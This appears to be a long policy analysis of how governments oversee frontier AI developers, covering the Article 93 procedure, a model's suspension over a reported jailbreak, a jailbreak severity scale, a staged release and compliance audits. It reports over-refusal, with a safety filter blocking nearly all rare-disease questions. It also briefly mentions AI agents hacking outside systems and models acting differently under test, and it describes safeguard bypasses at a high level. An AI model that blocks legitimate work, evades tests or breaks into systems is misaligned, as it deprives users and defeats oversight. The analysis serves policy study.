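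Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what companies stand to gain by warning that their own products could endanger humanity. One answer is influence, because a company that describes the danger convincingly is likely to be asked for the solution. It may then propose rules it already meets but smaller rivals would find expensive. It may also define the problem narrowly, as OpenAI's proposed amendment arguably does. The concern is greater because California's SB 53 was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

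The main reply is that officials can't write good rules alone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53's approach because frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and show the evidence, and public bodies do the checking. In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI had the full records of what its agents had done and why. A regulator that refused to talk to the company would have understood the incident less well. Companies also sometimes argue for stricter rules. OpenAI's amendment, though narrow, would toughen a law that the company had opposed.

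This argument supports listening to companies, but it does little to support letting them write the standards. Much of the expertise moves between companies and government anyway. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves spread knowledge and do not show that anyone's judgment was biased, but they mean that an official may be regulating a former colleague or a future employer.

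Governments can take some simple precautions, such as publishing a list of their meetings with developers, the topics discussed and any draft text that a company supplied. The European Commission and British ministers already publish many of their meetings with outside interests. Governments can keep security details secret and still disclose that a meeting took place. They can also appoint advisers who take no money from developers. Members of the EU's scientific panel, for example, must not have ties to them. Governments can also make staff wait before moving to a company they have overseen. Officials should hear from groups with different interests too, such as Hugging Face, open-source developers and the hospitals that depend on vulnerable software. They can have more confidence in a developer's definition if the developer can defend it when questioned by an organisation that its model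 has hacked.

### What rival developers may agree on

Competition law also limits what companies can agree among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both cover agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. An agreement among leading developers to delay their next models by six months could look like limiting output, even if every company joined for safety reasons.

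American courts give such reasons little weight. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. Encouragement from officials does not guarantee protection either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by arguing that the government knew about it and approved. The developers that signed Trump's accord should therefore be careful about what they discuss at their regular meetings.

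Cooperation on standards can hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The companies were allowed to hold technical talks, but they used them to reach this agreement. Cooperation among AI developers could hold safety back in the same way if they treated a shared standard as the most that any of them would offer.

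Much useful cooperation is still lawful. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers can generally warn one another about a jailbreak, publish a common test or write a voluntary standard through an open process that leaves each company free to go further. Exchanging launch dates, prices or plans for unreleased products is legally riskier. A government body or an independent organisation can collect that information from each company separately and share only what the others need for safety.

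If the aim is for developers to slow down together, a law or an order that applies to each of them is safer under antitrust law than a private pact, because the companies do not have to agree on anything with one another. American officials could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The procedure is awkward, and using it for AI safety would revive the argument over how broadly a law from the Korean War can be applied. But it would involve officials in the discussions and leave a record of what the companies had agreed.

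## Asking for stronger safeguards, limits or withdrawal

When a test or an incident report reveals a danger, officials can ask the developer to fix a single fault, strengthen its safeguards, limit who may use the model, delay a release or take the model off the market. The more a request burdens the developer and its customers, the stronger the evidence for it should be. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

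### From a repair to a withdrawal

| Request | Evidence officials should have | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault | A failure that the developer's engineers can reproduce | Some engineering time |
| Strengthen safeguards | Signs of a wider weakness, such as several bypasses that work for the same reason | More legitimate requests blocked by mistake |
| Limit users | Test results showing that the model adds to what criminals can already do, and that its safeguards do not reliably stop them | Excluded customers fall behind those with access |
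| Delay release | A specific question about a serious harm that more testing could answer by a set date | Lost revenue for the developer and a longer wait for users |
| Withdraw the model | A serious danger that existing tools do not already pose, and reasons why a milder measure would be too weak or too slow | Everyone who relies on the model loses it |

Officials don't need to prove that anyone was harmed before asking for a repair, because a repair takes little effort and the developer usually wants it too. Stronger safeguards are harder to justify because they affect legitimate users. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 3% of the rest would stop one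 more harmful request, but also about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the additional harmful request was for help with a pathogen, but not if it was for a crude phishing email.

Safety filters can block a lot of legitimate work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases. Anthropic had designed the system to pass blocked requests to a weaker model, but in these tests the refused questions got no answer from that model either. A government that asks for a stronger filter should therefore also ask the developer to measure how much legitimate work it blocks.

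Before officials restrict who can use a model or delay its release, they need a recent comparison of the model with what people can already get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a capability that seems advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. Restrictions on users should come with published criteria for who qualifies, and a delay should have an end date, so that neither lasts long after the reason for it has gone.

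Withdrawal is the hardest of the three to justify because businesses and individuals already depend on the model. In an emergency, officials may have to act before the evidence is complete, but they should then have to produce it within days or let the order lapse.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act sets out a procedure for the European Commission to request such measures from providers of general-purpose models. Under paragraph 1, the Commission can request three kinds of measure, but only where "necessary and appropriate".

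Under point (a), the Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54. These set out basic duties, such as drawing up technical documentation, publishing a summary of training data and, for companies outside the EU, appointing a representative. The Commission could use this point against a company that had not published the summary. It only has to identify the duty the company has not met.

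Point (b) covers mitigation measures, such as a stronger filter. It applies only if the Commission's evaluation of the model under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk ...". The Act does not define "serious and substantiated". On an ordinary reading, the possible harm must be grave and the Commission must have evidence of the risk, but the Commission can act before the harm happens. A rival's complaint or a newspaper story could prompt an evaluation but not replace it. A danger limited to one company's customers would probably not count as a risk at Union level.

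Under point (c), the Commission may ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have.

Oddly, point (c) does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, it lets the Commission ask for a model's removal without one, even though the Commission needs an evaluation to ask for a better filter. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and removal is hardly "necessary" if a better filter would be enough. Even so, the Commission would do well to commit to evaluating a model before asking for its withdrawal, except in urgent cases.

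Under paragraph 2, the AI Office "may" start a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. The provider cannot insist on a dialogue, but Article 94 applies protections from EU product law that normally give it at least ten working days to respond before a decision against it, except in urgent cases.

Under paragraph 3, if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer might offer, for example, to keep a cyber filter switched on and have outsiders test it every three months. The company avoids a harsher measure, and the Commission gets a promise that the company can't quietly drop. The disadvantage is that the company drafts the terms, so the Commission should have the offer tested before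 accepting it.

Although Article 93 speaks of requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

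Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that other technology executives also warned the administration. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

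The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no further details. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Fortune (2026)). In Politico's account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". These accounts are compatible if Amodei saw his answer as a request for evidence and the officials took it as a refusal.

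At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

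Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China. Applying one to a running model was new. These rules concern the military intelligence services of particular countries, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for using them to restrict every foreign person in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply.

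A customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order set aside. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking about this new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers the controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

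The models came back in stages. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first because Anthropic and the government knew who its users were. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

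### Was the flaw dangerous?

The government feared that a hostile intelligence service could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. The worry was reasonable in principle, since UK AISI had already shown that an earlier Mythos model could break into a simulated company network. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the department a factual basis for its finding of unacceptable risk.

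But Amazon's finding did not show that anyone could access those abilities through Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work that its filters blocked out of caution.

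Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read a copy of the findings that Anthropic showed her. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that she wrote that what they described was not a jailbreak. She thought that defenders needed the capabilities in question and that the government had "scored an own goal". Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

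The officials' "proof" and Anthropic's tests may both have been sound. The NSA could confirm that the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not deny. The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, and there is no answer to that in the letter or in any public government document.

### The terms for lifting the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If exactly 1% of independent attempts succeeded, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring accounts can catch repeated attempts, but the 99% figure does not account for monitoring or for bypasses that use other techniques.

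The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvement was worth the extra false alarms. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** officials can test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
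- **Information:** the company will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- **Joint research:** it will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard:** it will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation standards.

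None of these commitments includes a deadline or a test result that would stop a release. Lutnick wrote in a letter, described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, that Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane called this a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

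A decision under Article 93 would set out the commitments that bind the company. Anthropic's promises are voluntary, but it could lose its most important products if it breaks one. It also has to guess what counts as a breach, since phrases such as "significant jailbreaks" leave much room for disagreement.

### Evidence, notice and proportion

Officials could have obtained the most useful missing evidence with little effort by asking CAISI to give the same tasks to Fable 5 and a few older models. If the older models had failed, the case for a quick restriction would have been much stronger. If they had succeeded, officials could have asked for a repair and left Fable 5 online. Officials should also make this comparison because a warning may come from an interested party. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Its warning deserved attention, but officials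 also needed to consider that it might be exaggerated.

Anthropic also needed to know what the government had found, because engineers can hardly fix a fault without a description of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, says the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Officials could have shown the details to Anthropic's security staff in confidence, though they may have had good reasons to keep them out of a letter that could leak. Fortune (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat.

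The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so nationality was a weak guide to risk. The government was reportedly concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's filters, yet the order also took Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, away from vetted defenders. Fable 5 already sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. As a milder measure, Anthropic could have sent all of them there for a few days while the two sides examined the evidence.

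The administration's best defence is that it had tried persuasion. An official called the controls "a last resort", and if Amodei would not offer any temporary measure, officials had few other options, since they could not use export controls to require a better filter. On that Friday they also could not be sure how bad the flaw was, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. These points could justify a suspension over a weekend, but they don't explain why the controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June.

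Anthropic argued, probably correctly, that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, every leading developer would essentially stop releasing new models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. Officials therefore can't require models to be free of jailbreaks before release, and have to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

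Suspensions like this one can also make developers more secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might keep more models in-house or tell the government less about vulnerabilities, since Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Foreign customers also have reason to be cautious. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a government can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order at any time without notice.

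### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version that Anthropic published in July rates a cyber jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
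- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

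Suppose a researcher gets past the safeguards of a hypothetical model, Model M, and the model then finds a flaw in a clinic's appointment software and writes working attack code on the first try. A free scanner can already find this flaw, and a public tool can exploit it.

| Criterion | Facts of the invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Free tools already do the same | 0, so the scoring stops |
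| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Would be 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Working code on the first try | Would be high |
| Discoverability | The researcher has told only the developer, in confidence | Would be 0 |

The result is CJS-0, and the developer can handle it as a routine repair. Suppose instead that the flaw was previously unknown and affected software in thousands of hospitals. The capability gain would be well above zero, so the other scores would count. The jailbreak would still be narrow and secret, which would keep the total down, but assessors could raise the level because a new and critical flaw in widely used software can justify an urgent response on its own. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example that Anthropic itself rates CJS-4, in which a prompt already circulating in public stops a model from refusing many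 kinds of attack request.

Anthropic says the Amazon finding involved no capability gain, so its own scale would give the case the lowest rating. This doesn't make the scale wrong, since capability gain is what officials most needed to know in June, but it is a good reason for someone other than a developer to do the scoring. Resilient Cyber makes a similar point and suggests giving the job to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project, so he also has a stake in who does the scoring.

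He also draws a lesson from CVSS, the standard 0–10 score for software flaws. For years American agencies used it to decide what to repair first, although the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system was. The government has since replaced that approach. The jailbreak scale has the same weakness, because a bypass does much more damage if the model controls a company's servers than if it answers customers' questions.

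Comparing what a jailbreak enables with what other tools already allow can also mislead officials. If five developers' models all have the same dangerous weakness, each company can point to the other four and claim that jailbreaking its own model adds no capability. Officials would be right not to single out one model, but they should ask all five developers to fix the weakness.

The draft also does not specify when officials should intervene. Anthropic promises to start applying preliminary fixes at once for the most severe jailbreaks, but no level triggers a limit on users or a withdrawal. Governments could leave CJS-0 and CJS-1 to the developer, set a deadline for repairs at CJS-2, ask the developer to restrict the affected function at CJS-3, and consider suspending the whole model only at CJS-4. They would need to agree on these thresholds before the next dispute, because both sides will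 find a threshold harder to accept once they know how it affects a particular product.

### The negotiated release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

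| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reason | A reported jailbreak | The model's general level of cyber ability |
| Form | Export-control order | Request |
| Notice | Hours | OpenAI had already briefed officials on its plans |
| Who had access during the restrictions | Nobody at first, then more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies at first |
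| Outcome | Fable 5 back after about two and a half weeks, with a new classifier | General release 13 days after the preview began |

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with the government, which gave feedback. The preview also let OpenAI check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. A small release is useful for this because the developer can correct an overactive filter before it frustrates millions of people.

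The evidence for limiting users was mixed, but a short preview was a defensible precaution for a model this capable. On one test of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

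The request to OpenAI was better timed and more proportionate than the order against Anthropic, since nobody yet depended on the model and some defenders could use it at once. But OpenAI was negotiating while Fable 5 was still offline, so it knew what refusing might lead to. Critics saw the process as licensing in practice.

It was also unclear what OpenAI had to show before the limits ended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that decisions on timing rested "entirely with the companies". No agency published a finding explaining why it was safe for 20 companies to have the model on 26 June and for everyone to have it on 9 July. A one-page statement of the open questions at the start, and of the answers at the end, would have helped the next developer prepare.

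### Open weights and internal use

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening because the model ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. No developer can switch off an open-weight model once others have downloaded its weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the leading open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

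A government could still ask the sites that host the weights to remove them, and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This would deter casual users and slow the model's spread. It would not affect anyone who already had a copy, and news of the removal might prompt people to share copies. Officials who are worried about an open-weight model should therefore ask for a delay before publication. The developer could first offer the model for a few months through its own servers, where the developer can still switch it off, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears.

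Open-weight models also make withdrawing hosted ones less useful. If a freely available model can do the same harm, the withdrawal mostly inconveniences law-abiding customers. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that there was still a "question mark" over how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

Withdrawing a model from the market also leaves it inside the company. Point (c) of Article 93 covers only a model's availability on the market, so a developer could comply and keep using the model for its own research. The American order went a little further by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, but it placed no limit on what the model did. An order to delete the model would be hard to enforce because weights are easy to copy and, as Barnett notes, verifying that no copies remain may be infeasible.

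Officials can instead ask for internal versions of the same steps, such as better monitoring, fewer staff with access, no internet connection or a pause in a particular kind of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes steps of this kind. After the break-ins by its agents, the company added a monitoring classifier to its training environments. It resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them by hand. It also began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A government that asks for a model's withdrawal should also ask which internal uses will continue, with which safeguards, and who will monitor them.

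## Checking and enforcing compliance

A developer that agrees to a request may still carry it out late, only partly, or not at all. Officials can find out whether it complied by reading its documents, testing the model, sending in outside auditors, talking to staff, or hearing from a whistleblower. Each method can miss violations, so officials need at least two, including one that the developer does not control.

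| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company promised, decided and recorded | Problems the company has left out or has not noticed |
| Direct tests | How one version of a model behaves on one day | Internal models, later versions, and behaviour that changes when the model suspects a test |
| Outside audit | Whether daily practice matches the written policy | Anything outside the agreed scope or that the company declines to show |
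| Reports from staff | How a rule works in practice, and where people ignore it | What staff do not know or are afraid to say |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment and ignored warnings | Failures that nobody inside has recognised, and facts known only to other teams |

Documents are the easiest evidence to check, but they can't contain what the company doesn't know. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that the company had not noticed earlier. An official who asked for the records halfway through that period would presumably have found nothing wrong.

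If a model behaves differently for customers than it does in official tests, a few test prompts each month might reveal the difference. Officials should send them from ordinary accounts, so that the developer can't give the testers special treatment. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it ran. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured the exhaust on the road.

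Neither method would reveal a warning that managers had ignored. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Officials who want to hear about such warnings should choose which employees to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

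Some employees will talk only if the law protects them. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A contractor's employees might have even less protection, though they may also know about dangers. A contractor set up the test behind Meta's break-in, for example.

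The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among the ten gaps it identifies in the law. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonable institutions for governing AI but were weaker at verification and compliance.

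### How companies kept earlier promises

The broadest check so far covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined a year later. It used a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave credit for behaviour the company had publicly disclosed.

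OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the sixteen companies averaged a little over half. They did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores are most useful as a measure of how much outsiders can verify. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to say little about security, so the scores don't show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. Some commitments suited companies that train their own models better than those that build on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can check.

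Vague promises also make it hard to settle whether a company has broken them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its version of a system card, and published one some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was keeping its promises. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results and did not specify whether the commitments covered experimental releases, so both sides had an argument.

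In May 2026, METR published an outside review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It thought the staff survey cited in the report was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Checking only whether Anthropic had published a report would not have revealed that it gave inadequate evidence for a conclusion that was probably right.

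### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. As Mascellino sets out, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

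1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
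4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord sets no deadlines or penalties and names nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates none.

Its supporters see this as a strength. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

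The accord has some advantages over existing laws. It covers training as well as deployment, while many rules apply only once a model is released. It also gives safety staff and auditors someone to go to above the chief executive. And it includes Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

A company could set up all four layers and still have poor controls, because the accord doesn't specify how good the controls must be. The company chooses its own auditor, and the reports go to the board, not to the government or the public. If the board ignores a bad report, outsiders may never know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

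A body with the power to order a check may choose not to use it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, could have asked for an external review of the August risk report but had not done so when the report came out.

The signatories acquired some deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's task force, the SI Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to:

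| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

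The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the steps is also awkward. An auditor hired in December may have no standards to audit against until the end of January. If it helps write them in the meantime, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee may meet on or before the day the standards take effect, so its first review could confirm little more than that the documents exist.

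The White House could get much more from these commitments by asking each company to publish its auditor's name and fee, what the auditor may examine, and the date of its first public report.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers can find things that no one could learn from a company's public documents. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best example, and it also shows how much the public may have to accept without being able to check.

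It concerned the speed of AI research. If AI helps a company improve its models much faster, safeguards and outside oversight may not keep up. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project.

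METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also let them read a private version of its August risk report.

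The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked nor got to try the models themselves.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

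In the public version of its report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

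A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR could see these omissions because it had both versions of the report. Officials who receive a confidential version should also compare it with the public one.

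Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's work may not have prompted this statement, since Anthropic had already warned investors in the week METR published that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

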